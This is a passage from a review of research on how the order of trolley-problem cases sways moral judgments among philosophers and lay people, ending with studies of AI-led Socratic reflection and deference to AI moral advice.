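People in the reflection condition took about twice as long as those without the special instructions. Their median times were 98 seconds for the first case and 66 for the second, compared with 49 and 34 seconds. Reflection also made people less likely to give both cases the same rating: 39% did so, compared with 54% of the others. But they were no less influenced by the order of the cases.

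People responded to the reflection condition by taking longer and drawing more distinctions between the cases, but which case came first still affected whether they drew one. So an AI assistant probably can't protect a user from the order effect just by telling her to pause and consider both sides before answering. The experiment doesn't show whether much longer reflection would help, since people in the reflection condition typically spent less than two minutes on a case.

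#### Ethics specialists

The gap was 30 points for ethics specialists and 10 points for other philosophers, but the evidence does not establish that specialists were more easily swayed. Only 99 specialists gave usable answers, about 50 in each order, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = .06). Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made eleven comparisons between groups of philosophers. If those comparisons were independent and expertise made no difference, at least one result this strong would turn up about half the time.

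The order effect was significant among specialists alone, which is good evidence that ethics professors are not immune to it. It is unknown whether they are more or less susceptible than other philosophers. The specialists' figures combine the Push and Drop pairs, so they are not directly comparable with the 24% and 45% for Push alone.

#### People who thought their opinions were stable

Among the philosophers, 77% said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of the double effect, 20% claimed expertise on them, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the other philosophers. At least on these cases, then, people's confidence that they have already made up their minds is a poor predictor of whether order will influence them.

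The same participants also made choices about a disease or a nuclear accident. In one version, 800 people will die unless someone acts, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Psychologists call this a framing effect because only the description of the outcomes changes. Order also mattered, since answers to the second problem moved towards those typical of the first problem's wording.

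Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson would rate Push and Switch the same in one order and differently in the other. There may well be a level of expertise at which the effect disappears, but they found no evidence of one.

### The effect on principles did not reappear

The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when Push or Drop came first. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the 2012 result. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 12 points in this opposite direction to 6 points in the 2012 direction. The 16-point difference found in 2012 is well outside that range.

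Differences between the two experiments might explain this. The second included Drop, asked half the participants to reflect, and replaced the cases about luck and omissions with the disease and nuclear problems. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original. They judged Push, received no special instructions and did not know about earlier research on philosophers' responses. Of these, 22 of the 40 who saw Switch first (55%) and 14 of the 26 who saw Push first (54%) supported the doctrine. This sample is too small to rule out a difference of 16 percentage points in the wider population.

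Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that the mixed results fit their view that context strongly influences which principles philosophers endorse. But if the view is compatible with both finding and not finding the effect, neither result supports it much. The two experiments and the studies of lay people all support the claim that order changes verdicts, but the claim that it also changes theories rests mainly on the first experiment. The 62% and 46% are therefore not an established fact about philosophers, and an assistant that changes someone's verdict on Switch won't necessarily change her moral theory.

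There was some evidence that the choice of cases, separately from their order, affected which principles participants endorsed. Participants said whether it is morally better, worse or the same to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way when helping several others. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine of the double effect after Push (60%) than after Drop (50%), although the doctrine does not distinguish between Push and Drop. Those who saw Push may have felt that it was much worse than Switch because of the physical contact, and then accepted the doctrine as a convenient explanation.

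Order might also influence moral theory over a longer period than any questionnaire can cover. Michael Otsuka suggested this in a 2008 article about the Loop case, a variant in which the side track leads back towards the five, so the trolley will kill them unless it hits the one. Many philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley in this case, even though the one person's body seems to be the means of saving the others. Otsuka proposed that they might have thought otherwise if Thomson had introduced the case alongside Push instead of Switch. In a lecture course, Otsuka presented Push and then a new looping case before Switch, and most students who gave an opinion said that killing the one was impermissible in both Push and the looping case.

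A show of hands in one course, with no comparison group, is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend. Otsuka's suggestion is still plausible, but it would be very hard to test because nearly every philosopher who could take part already knows the cases.

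### The objection that philosophers already know the cases

Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that familiar cases are unsuitable for comparing philosophers with lay people. A lay person who reads Switch has to work out an answer, whereas a philosopher who has taught it for twenty years can remember one. A remembered answer should not depend on which case came first, so an order effect among philosophers needs a special explanation.

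The effect may come from philosophers who never settled on an answer, or who think "good" and "bad" are the wrong terms for such an act. If those philosophers do not rely on their reactions to trolley cases in their work, their unstable judgments do not undermine anyone's theory. The philosophers who do rely on such reactions might have stable judgments.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers in 2015 how familiar they were with the cases and whether their opinions were stable, partly to answer this objection. Those who claimed stable opinions were just as susceptible to order effects. These self-reports are not conclusive, because a professor may not want to admit to an unstable opinion on a subject she teaches, and people may interpret "stable" differently. A better test would recruit philosophers who have defended a particular verdict in print and see whether order changes it. Until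 someone does that, the experiments show only that most of the usual signs of expertise don't predict immunity to order effects, not that every philosopher is susceptible.

### The objection that survey answers are not considered judgments

Another objection is that questionnaires record quick reactions, whereas philosophers base their theories on judgments they have thought about. Horvath gives two replies. Deliberate thinking has its own biases, so nobody can assume that it would correct quick reactions. Other experiments have found that more reflective people are no less affected by irrelevant factors when they judge philosophical cases. The 2015 reflection condition supports this reply, but mainly for reflection that lasts a minute or two. A philosopher who writes a paper about the trolley problem may think about it for months, discuss it with colleagues and answer their objections.

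A more radical version of the objection is that philosophers do not rely on such reactions at all. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen use close readings of famous papers to argue that philosophers give reasons for their verdicts. One example is Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which describes people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck. Gettier writes that such a belief is true "by the sheerest coincidence", which is a reason for denying that it is knowledge. If Deutsch and Cappelen are right, experiments that record only verdicts have left out most of what philosophers do.

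Horvath finds this convincing and recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions, because other people can then examine the argument. The same advice would suit a reflection assistant, which could ask a user why diverting the trolley seems acceptable instead of only recording the verdict. But someone's reaction to Push may lead her to accept one of the argument's premises, such as that nobody should be used as a mere means. The order of the cases could then affect the argument as well as the verdict.

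Arguments may also have less influence on verdicts than philosophers expect. Horvath describes an experiment by Tomasz Wysocki (2017) about someone who happens to look at a stopped clock when it shows the right time. Participants read an argument for or against saying that this person knows the time, and neither argument significantly changed their judgment. Similarly, in the legal experiments, a speech about drawing lots had less effect than judging a case in which people drew lots.

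### Later tests of moral philosophers

In 2020 Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer tested philosophers who specialized or had competence in ethics. They used two versions of a trolley case like Push, one with two options (pushing or doing nothing) and one that added four others. According to Horvath's survey, the ethicists were no less susceptible to order effects than lay people. The order of the two versions had a highly significant effect on the ethicists but no significant effect on lay people. This is surprising, because both versions include pushing and doing nothing.

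Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, then compared lay people and moral philosophers on five effects other than order. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five people. A man on a pier can divert it by making a loud noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether the man should make the noise, and the question mentioned either the five who would be saved or the fisherman who would be killed. A second scenario used a disease-type choice, and the others varied, for example, the story's point of view and whether there was an additional, less attractive option.

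Framing influenced both groups across the five scenarios. The overall effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not significant. The disease framing clearly affected the philosophers. The wording of the shark question significantly affected lay people but had no detectable effect on philosophers, which suggests that training may help with some biases but not others.

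That conclusion is tentative. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. Wiegmann also granted in a discussion of the study that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he expected it to replicate. Everyone saw the five scenarios in the same sequence, so the study does not directly test order effects. Even if the advantage is real, Horvath and Wiegmann note that nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist.

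Some of the other evidence against philosophers has not held up. Tobia and colleagues reported that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or someone else doing it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, although their experiment was large enough to detect it. Another early study reported that the smell of a disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments, but Horvath doubts that finding because similar experiments have failed to replicate. Smells do not seem to sway philosophers' judgments easily, but the order effect has appeared in several experiments and does not depend on the findings that failed. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) makes this distinction in its title.

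### What philosophical training teaches

Horvath cites a study in which order affected how chess masters solved problems but did not affect grandmasters, who are stronger still. Immunity to order effects may therefore require a very high degree of mastery. Chess players reach that level by studying thousands of positions and quickly finding out whether they judged each one correctly. A philosopher gets no such feedback if reading about Push first leads her to misjudge Switch.

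Prinzing and Vazquez report that philosophers are, on average, better at logical reasoning, more reflective and more open-minded than other people. They found no evidence that studying philosophy produces these differences, and some seem to exist because people who already have these qualities choose the subject. Philosophers' judgments still show order effects, so these qualities do not guarantee stable verdicts.

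Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy students at the University of Warsaw to see how training changes judgments about cases. They questioned 226 students after each semester over three and a half years. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023), they concluded that the students' judgments changed because they had learned the standard interpretation of particular cases, not because they had acquired a general skill at judging them. Such knowledge would be little help with a new case, such as a decision about a relative's medical treatment. It does not seem to protect philosophers reliably from order effects even on Switch and Push, two of the most familiar cases in ethics.

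## What causes order effects and whether they are errors

Philosophers who have taught the trolley cases for years still judge Switch more harshly after Push, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed that people want to be consistent, reuse a principle, carry over an emotion, or attend to a different part of Switch after seeing Push. Each proposal has to explain why Push usually lowers approval of Switch while Switch barely changes judgments of Push. Whether the effect is a mistake depends partly on its cause. A person who changes her mind about Switch because she noticed something relevant in Push has a better excuse than one who is merely still upset.

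Much of the evidence comes from six online experiments with people from a British panel, reported in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014). Besides Switch and Push, the experiments included a case called PosPush, in which three people stand on the track and a fourth stands further along it. If nobody acts, the train hits the three, and their bodies stop it before it reaches the fourth. A bystander can save the three by pushing them off the track, but the train then kills the fourth. Participants rated whether the person in each story should act, from 1 (certainly no) to 6 (certainly yes).

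| Case rated | Other case in the pair | Average when first | Average when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Switch, 1,000 people at risk | Push, 1,000 people at risk | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| Push, 1,000 people at risk | Switch, 1,000 people at risk | 3.08 | 3.37 |

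### A wish to be consistent

A wish to be consistent could explain why Switch ratings fall after Push. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to kill one person to save several may feel bound to say the same about the next case, unless she can point to a difference that matters. But the same wish should also make people who have approved of diverting the trolley more willing to push, and in most experiments it does not.

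Schwitzgebel and Cushman dealt with this problem by adding that people feel more strongly about Push and that, when the two judgments conflict, they keep the stronger one and adjust the weaker one. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this idea by raising the number of people at risk from three to 1,000. The average for Push then rose to 3.08, close to the middle of the scale, and the average for Switch moved further from the middle. If strong judgments resist order effects, Push should now have changed and Switch should not have. Instead, Switch fell by 1.28 points after Push, slightly more than the 1.13-point drop in a comparison group with three people at risk, and Push did not change significantly.

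This result counts against the idea, though a rating measures confidence only indirectly, since an average near the middle can come from people who are each quite sure but disagree. A wish to be consistent also can't explain the contrast effect in the legal experiments, where people judged one killing more harshly after judging another leniently.

### A principle carried over from Push

Lanteri and colleagues suggested that Push makes people think of the victim's right not to be harmed, which they then apply to the person on the side track. An experiment by Mihailov and colleagues gives this some support. They asked about 150 people whether the person acting in Switch and in Push had broken the rule not to kill. People who had judged Push first were more inclined to say that diverting the trolley broke the rule, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .053).

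Wiegmann and Waldmann object that people who approve of Switch should likewise carry over a concern for the people it saves, and become more willing to push. But people can approve of Switch just by accepting that saving more lives is a good reason to act, and a prohibition can override that reason. Someone who draws a prohibition from Push, however, has to apply it to every case it covers.

PosPush creates a harder problem. If people learn from Push that they must not cause an innocent person's death, they should become less willing to push the three off the track, because that causes the death of the fourth, but their ratings did not fall. If they learn only that nobody may use a person as a means, they have no reason to condemn diverting the trolley either. The explanation needs a principle that forbids sending a train towards someone but allows removing the people who block its way. Some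 people may hold such a principle, but nobody has shown that Push makes them think of it. Wiegmann and colleagues also found that having people think about a rule before they judged a case made no difference.

### Emotion left over from Push

In early versions of Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, an automatic emotional reaction leads people to condemn pushing, while slower reasoning about costs and benefits leads them to approve of diverting. Mihailov and colleagues describe how this could produce the asymmetry. In their account, the aversion people feel to Push lingers and makes diverting the trolley seem worse. Reasoning about Switch has no comparable effect on Push, because the thought of pushing someone provokes a new aversion regardless of what came before.

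If so, PosPush should also have seemed worse just after Push, but it did not. A defender of the theory could reply that the pleasure of rescuing three people cancels the aversion, but this is an addition made to fit the result. Wiegmann and Waldmann also cite two studies that found no difference in emotional involvement between Push and Switch. Horne and Powell asked people to report their own emotions, and Nakamura analysed responses to 62 dilemmas.

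Physical contact makes Push particularly unpleasant, so removing it should weaken an effect that depends on emotion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found an effect of about the same size when a lever dropped the victim into the boxcar's path. Mihailov and colleagues found a weaker effect in their trapdoor experiment, as we would expect if emotion were the cause, but they argue that the ratings of the two cases were closer to begin with, which left less room for the order to change them. Dropping someone through a trapdoor is still horrible, so neither experiment shows that order effects can occur without emotion.

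### Attention to one causal path

Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the effect in terms of attention. They compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing of an object with prongs. Most people count four prongs if they see this drawing first, but three if they have just seen a similar, unambiguous drawing.

In Push, the events form a single causal chain from the push to the victim's death to the rescue. A person can trace the chain from the push to the death and stop there, but can't reach the rescue without passing the death. In Switch, turning the trolley has two separate results, since it saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the side track. If the trolley stopped just after turning, the people on the main track would still be safe. A person can therefore think of the act mainly as saving or mainly as killing.

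Someone who reads Push and then Switch would go through these steps:

1. She reads Push, and the path from the push to the death stands out. She judges the act wrong.
2. She reads Switch and treats it as a similar case, so she looks for a matching path.
3. She finds one in the path from the lever to the death on the side track.
4. That path now stands out more than the path to the rescue. Diverting the trolley looks more like killing, and she approves of it less.

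In the opposite order, the path from the lever to the rescue stands out first. Push contains no matching path, because the only way to the rescue runs through the victim, so she judges Push as she would have without seeing the other case first. The theory also requires people to rate the two cases differently when they see each alone, since otherwise their ratings have little room to change.

This theory correctly predicts that Push and PosPush do not affect each other. PosPush is also a single chain, but in the reverse order, because saving the three lets the train reach the fourth. The theory also predicts that PosPush will make people more favourable to Switch by drawing attention to the rescue. Ratings of Switch did rise, from 4.28 to 4.69, but the evidence is weak (p = .07).

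The same pattern appeared in stories without trolleys. In one, three people are trapped in a burning building. Depending on the version, a bystander can free them by using an injured man as a battering ram or by pressing a button that puts out the fire but suffocates him. Across three such stories, average approval of the side-effect version fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when it followed a version that used someone as a means, while approval of the latter hardly changed. The effect also occurred when the two stories had different settings, so an assistant could not count on avoiding it by switching from a trolley story to one set in a hospital.

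In the last experiment, people rated each act on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while Push stayed at about 2.5 in either order. This is the most direct evidence that Push changes how people see Switch. It does not establish whether that change comes before or after the change in moral judgment, since people may call diverting the trolley killing because they have already decided it is wrong.

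The theory predicts that judgments of Push will not change when it follows Switch, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's large 2015 experiment found that people judged Push slightly less bad in that order. The theory also does not explain the contrast effect in the legal cases.

### Sacrificing teacups

Mihailov and colleagues' teacup experiments kept the causal structure of the trolley cases but removed almost everything upsetting, and order still changed people's answers. A lingering aversion to harming someone can't explain this, so the result weakens the emotional explanation, at least as an account of all order effects.

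But the effect was symmetric, since people also approved more of throwing a cup after they had considered diverting the train. Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory rules this out, because the thrown cup is the means of saving the others, just as the victim is in Push. Mihailov and colleagues still think that their experiments as a whole support the causal theory. They suggest that causal paths matter less to people when the thing sacrificed has no moral status, and that a high rating of one act may anchor the rating of the next.

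A wish to be consistent predicts the symmetric result more directly. Most people approved of both acts, so they had no strong objection to throwing a cup that would keep them from treating the two alike. But a wish to be consistent doesn't explain why the order made no significant difference when people judged whether the same acts broke a household rule. More than one process probably causes order effects. The causal theory best explains the asymmetry when lives are at stake, but it can't be relied on to predict the effect of every pair of cases.

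### The question-order equality

Researchers have found a numerical regularity in a different kind of order effect, the kind that occurs in opinion surveys. Suppose a survey contains two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and half the respondents answer them in the opposite order. Under the question-order equality, the share of people who give the same answer to both questions is equal in the two orders:

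P(A yes, then B yes) + P(A no, then B no) = P(B yes, then A yes) + P(B no, then A no)

Answers can still change with question order, but the changes have to balance. If "yes to A and no to B" becomes five percentage points more common, "no to A and yes to B" must become five points less common.

Busemeyer and Wang (2015) explain the equality with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In the simplest such model, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length one on a flat page. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles. The chance of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis, and answering turns the arrow onto that axis. Let θ be the angle between the "yes" axes of the two questions, which is also the angle between their "no" axes. Someone who says yes to A then says yes to B with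 probability cos²θ, and someone who says no to A then says no to B with the same probability. The chance of two matching answers is therefore cos²θ, whichever question comes first. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that the equality holds automatically in all models that represent answers by projections.

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) found strong support for the equality in 70 US national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. The changes in the two kinds of mixed answer had a correlation of −.82, close to the −1 that a perfect balance would give. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* offers ordinary probability models in reply, so the result does not show that only quantum models work.

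The equality probably does not hold for moral cases. Hardly anyone accepts pushing a person (Push) but rejects diverting the trolley (Switch). If nobody does, the share of people who answer the two cases differently equals the approval rate for Switch minus the approval rate for Push. An order effect that lowers only one of these rates must change this share. On that assumption, about half of Lanteri and colleagues' law students would have answered the two cases differently when Switch came first, and 30% when Push came first, though the groups were small.

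The equality also fails in the five-case series if ratings of 3 or below count as "no". When Switch came first, 14 of 25 people (56%) gave Push and Switch the same verdict, compared with 22 of 25 (88%) when Push came first. But three other cases came between Push and Switch, and Inside Science reports that the equality failed in a survey that had another question between the two being compared.

The larger experiments with philosophers are not a proper test, although their results look like further violations because the share giving Push and Switch identical ratings also depends on order. Someone who rates one act 5 and the other 6 gives different ratings but may be on the same side both times. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* develops separate models for rating scales.

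There is also a reason not to expect the equality to hold for moral dilemmas. According to *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015), the equality nearly held for a pair of survey questions about Bill Clinton and Al Gore. It clearly failed for questions about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, where people received background information before each question. Every moral dilemma presents a new story, so the quantum model would not be refuted if the equality failed there.

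### The case that order effects are errors

The order of the cases does not change the trolley, the people or what the bystander can do. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, explains the problem in terms of consistency. Someone who judges that diverting the trolley is wrong is committed to judging it wrong when a person with a Scottish accent tells the same story, and when the story comes second. If she would have judged it permissible when it came second, one of the two judgments must be mistaken.

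The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from such findings that order and wording affect moral intuitions (his term for strong, immediate moral beliefs) in so many circumstances that nobody is justified in relying on them without support from other beliefs.

### The case that people learn from the earlier case

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reply that most of the experiments do not isolate the effect of order. In most trolley studies, people answer after each case, so those who judge Switch second may have learned something from Push. They call the result an updating effect, and reserve "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that appears when people answer only after seeing all the material.

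An updating effect is not in itself a reason to distrust a judgment, because the earlier case may be relevant to the later one. Horne and Livengood draw on research about analogies, in which people store the common features of similar problems as a general pattern and revise it when they meet a new example. They also discuss an experiment in which people rated a general moral belief before and after reading about a surgeon who could kill one person to save others. The researchers hid this dilemma among many unrelated ones and labelled only the ends of the rating scale, which would have made it hard for people to remember their first rating and adjust it deliberately. A changed rating was therefore more likely to reflect a changed belief. Moreira and de Barros (2021) propose a similar model, in which each question is a small experiment that makes people reflect on what they believe.

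Horne and Livengood argue that perception, memory and testimony also depend on order, so anyone who distrusts every judgment affected by order would have to distrust almost everything. This is a good argument against distrusting all such judgments, but a moderate critic can accept it and still ask how large and common order effects are in moral judgment.

### Testing whether learning is enough

Learning can explain why a person changes her mind after seeing a case, but not why two groups still disagree once both have seen the same cases in different orders. Sarnoff (2025) notes in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* that order does not affect the final result of standard Bayesian reasoning, which adjusts confidence in proportion to the strength of the evidence. If one consideration doubles the odds that an act is wrong and another triples them, a person who takes both into account ends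 with odds six times as high, whichever comes first.

The first of two possible exceptions is that the order can itself be evidence. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from a child who sees the scowl first. In the experiments, however, the researchers chose the order at random, so it carries no information about the trolley cases.

The other exception involves uncertain evidence. Horne and Livengood discuss a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization, for a person who becomes more or less confident of some evidence e without being certain of it. Her new confidence in a claim p is then:

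Cr_new(p) = Cr_old(p | e) × Cr_new(e) + Cr_old(p | not e) × Cr_new(not e)

Suppose one experience leaves her 80% confident of e and another leaves her 30% confident. Whichever comes last sets her confidence in e, which affects her confidence in p. But the example assumes that an experience leads to the same confidence whatever she believed before. If she drops from 80% to 30%, she must have received strong evidence against e, and this evidence should still count if it arrives first. The order makes no difference if each experience contributes the same evidence whether it comes first or last.

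The 2013 experiment by Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull comes closest to the test needed, because people could revise their first answer. More than half of the gap in Switch ratings remained. Learning from the other case could explain the part that disappeared, but not the rest. Some people may have seen that they should revise and been reluctant to, but that reluctance isn't a reason for or against diverting a trolley. Reading both cases in advance did not remove the effect in Lombrozo's experiment either.

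The evidence from philosophers is less direct. A difference in their endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect would be a genuine order effect, but the difference found in 2012 did not reappear in 2015. The argument that learning does not explain their order effects therefore depends on their familiarity with the cases.

If people who have read both cases still reach different verdicts depending on which they read first, that suggests at least one group has not made full use of what it read, but we can't tell which. People who started with Push may be overlooking what makes Switch different, and people who started with Switch may be giving too little thought to the person on the side track. This reasoning assumes that the considerations support only one verdict. Someone who thinks they leave the Switch case open could find both verdicts reasonable, though it would still be odd for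 reading order to determine which one a person reaches.

### How often the order decides the answer

Demaree-Cotton accepts that order effects involve error but argues that they are too small to make moral intuitions unreliable. One of her examples is a study by Haidt and Baron in which a man selling a car lies about a defect, to a stranger in one version and to a friend in another. Of the people who read about the stranger first, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference as the chance that order determined a person's answer, which leaves a 78% chance that it did not.

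Demaree-Cotton calculates that, across 30 significant effects of order, wording and similar factors, an average of about 80% of judgments would have been the same either way. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%, and the remaining 20% is well below this. She also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than judgments of strange dilemmas, since framing affects people less when they have strong attitudes.

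Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, reply that experiments comparing separate groups can't accurately measure the size of these effects. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so Demaree-Cotton's figures are a minimum for the share of people affected. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four kinds of framing by giving the same people both versions, which avoids this cancellation, though people who recognize a question may repeat their earlier answer.

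Several factors can also influence the same judgment. If five independent factors each had a 20% chance of determining it, the chance that none of them did would be only about a third. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but notes that nobody had studied how such factors combine. Even if 80% of judgments are stable, fewer than 80% may be reliable, because a judgment can stay the same in every order and still be wrong.

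Demaree-Cotton's argument succeeds against the claim that order effects alone discredit moral intuition in general, but it is less reassuring about any particular hard case. In the five-case series, verdicts on Switch differed by 36 points, although she rightly warns that the groups were small. People are also most likely to want help from a reflection assistant when they have no settled view, which is when she would expect framing to matter most.

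Order seems to have less influence on which reasons people recognize. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh 2021) describes experiments in which James Andow asked whether particular facts count for or against an act, such as the fact that pushing a bystander will kill someone who would otherwise have survived. Order had little or no effect on the answers. In one experiment, only 72% agreed that this fact counts against pushing. In Dabbagh's own experiments, though, agreement with such statements rose to about 90% when the wording made clear that the question was not about whether the act is right overall.

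W. D. Ross held that we know directly which facts count for or against an act, but not what we should do once we have considered them all. People who agree that the deaths on both tracks matter can still disagree about diverting the trolley, so order may affect how much weight they give each death rather than whether they think it counts.

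## Experiments with conversations led by AI

In several experiments, talking to an AI changed people's opinions or their stated willingness to change them. The researchers compared these conversations with other activities or compared different kinds of AI. None of them tested whether the same questions or arguments led people to different conclusions in a different order, so the experiments don't show how much order contributed to the changes. More evidence about order comes from tests of language models' own moral verdicts, which often change when the same material is presented in a different order.

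### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI would be a better way to improve people's morals than biotechnology, which they considered dangerous and very controversial. Lara (2021) added in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI could do better than human teachers only if it helped people decide for themselves instead of influencing their behaviour directly.

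In *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (Nautilus, 2023), Jon Rueda, then a doctoral student in moral philosophy, says this assistant, also called SocrAI, would help users consider relevant facts and think more coherently. It would also show them the weak points in their arguments, but it would never tell them what to do. Other proposed assistants would learn a user's values and then recommend an action, which Rueda thinks would not improve the user's own ability to decide. Rueda also worries that an assistant could nudge people towards certain behaviour, or that people might start deferring to it.

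A rule against giving verdicts leaves SocrAI with many choices. Suppose the woman in the earlier example says it is right to divert the trolley because this saves more lives. SocrAI could ask about the Push case, which challenges her reason, or it could ask whether the person on the side track has any complaint, or what she would say to someone who refused to pull the lever. All of these are fair Socratic questions, and SocrAI has to decide which to ask first, when to leave a topic, and when to end the conversation. If it stops just after a counterexample, she may leave with more doubt than if it had waited for her reply.

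The opening case also affects what the user says, and a Socratic questioner looks for weak points in those statements. If SocrAI had opened with Push, the user might have said that nobody may use a person to stop a trolley, and the rest of the conversation would have tested that claim instead.

### Socratic dialogue about US policy

The working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments involving 5,000 participants on the research platform deliberation.io. In the Socratic condition, an AI prompted people to state the arguments for a position.

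The first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, compared this dialogue with three other activities: reflective writing, a conversation with an AI about regulating emotions, and using an AI to correct grammar. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after the other activities. The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed extreme comments less.

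The comparison with reflective writing is the most informative for a reflection assistant, because it shows that the dialogue did more than get people to think about the issue on their own. The second experiment had no reflective writing group, so its results could be partly due to people simply thinking about the issue.

An analysis of the transcripts linked the change to people considering more perspectives, not to better arguments. The effect was concentrated among people who had little confidence in their initial view, were easily influenced by cues from political elites, or rarely talked to supporters of the other party. It was largest for abortion, where the two parties' supporters had initially agreed most. After a month, only some of the changes remained.

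Participants reported the same sense of agency in all conditions, which the paper takes as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. This is weak evidence, because people can feel in charge of a conclusion that someone else's choice of questions helped to produce. The experiments compared different activities rather than different orders of the AI's questions, so they can't show whether the order contributed to the result.

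*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a study of reflection before group discussion, comes closer to testing the effect of question order. One group answers written questions in a fixed order, while a model selects each next question for another group. But the model also replies to what people say, so a difference between the two groups could come from the replies, the order of the questions or both.

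### A staged dialogue about intellectual humility

Some conversations aim to change how people hold their opinions, whatever those opinions are. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase people's willingness to accept that their beliefs may be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 adults in the United States to one of two conversations with the language model GPT-4.1. In the main condition, the conversation had three stages of about four minutes each:

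1. Participants recalled the main ideas of intellectual humility and explained them in their own words.
2. They applied these ideas to given scenarios and analysed their own responses.
3. They made up scenarios in which humility helps, or in which a lack of it causes problems, and justified them.

At every turn, the model gave a short response and asked one open question that built on the last answer. The comparison group spent the same time talking to the model about healthcare, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

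Participants rated themselves on six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", using a seven-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.26 points after the staged dialogue and by 0.07 in the comparison group. The difference of 0.19 points is moderate relative to how much individual changes varied (Hedges' g = 0.46), and it was just as large two weeks later. Scores rose by more than measurement error could easily explain for 14.5% of participants in the staged dialogue and 4.5% of those in the comparison group.

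The result may partly reflect participants learning what a humble person is supposed to say. For twelve minutes, the model promoted knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views and revising beliefs in light of evidence. Participants then answered a questionnaire about the same three ideas. Mahjabin and Baten reply that scores on such questionnaires correlate with relevant behaviour, such as seeking information, but they did not measure behaviour themselves.

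The three stages follow Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that arranges learning tasks from remembering to creating. The taxonomy gives a reason for the order, but everyone in the main condition went through the stages in that sequence. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the stages from that of the Socratic questions. If another group had started by making up scenarios and finished with the definitions, the experiment could have shown whether the order mattered.

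### Whether people respond to the reasons or the recommendation

SocrAI's supporters want it to ask questions partly because people might otherwise adopt an AI's conclusions without thinking. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested how people in the United Kingdom respond to advice on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

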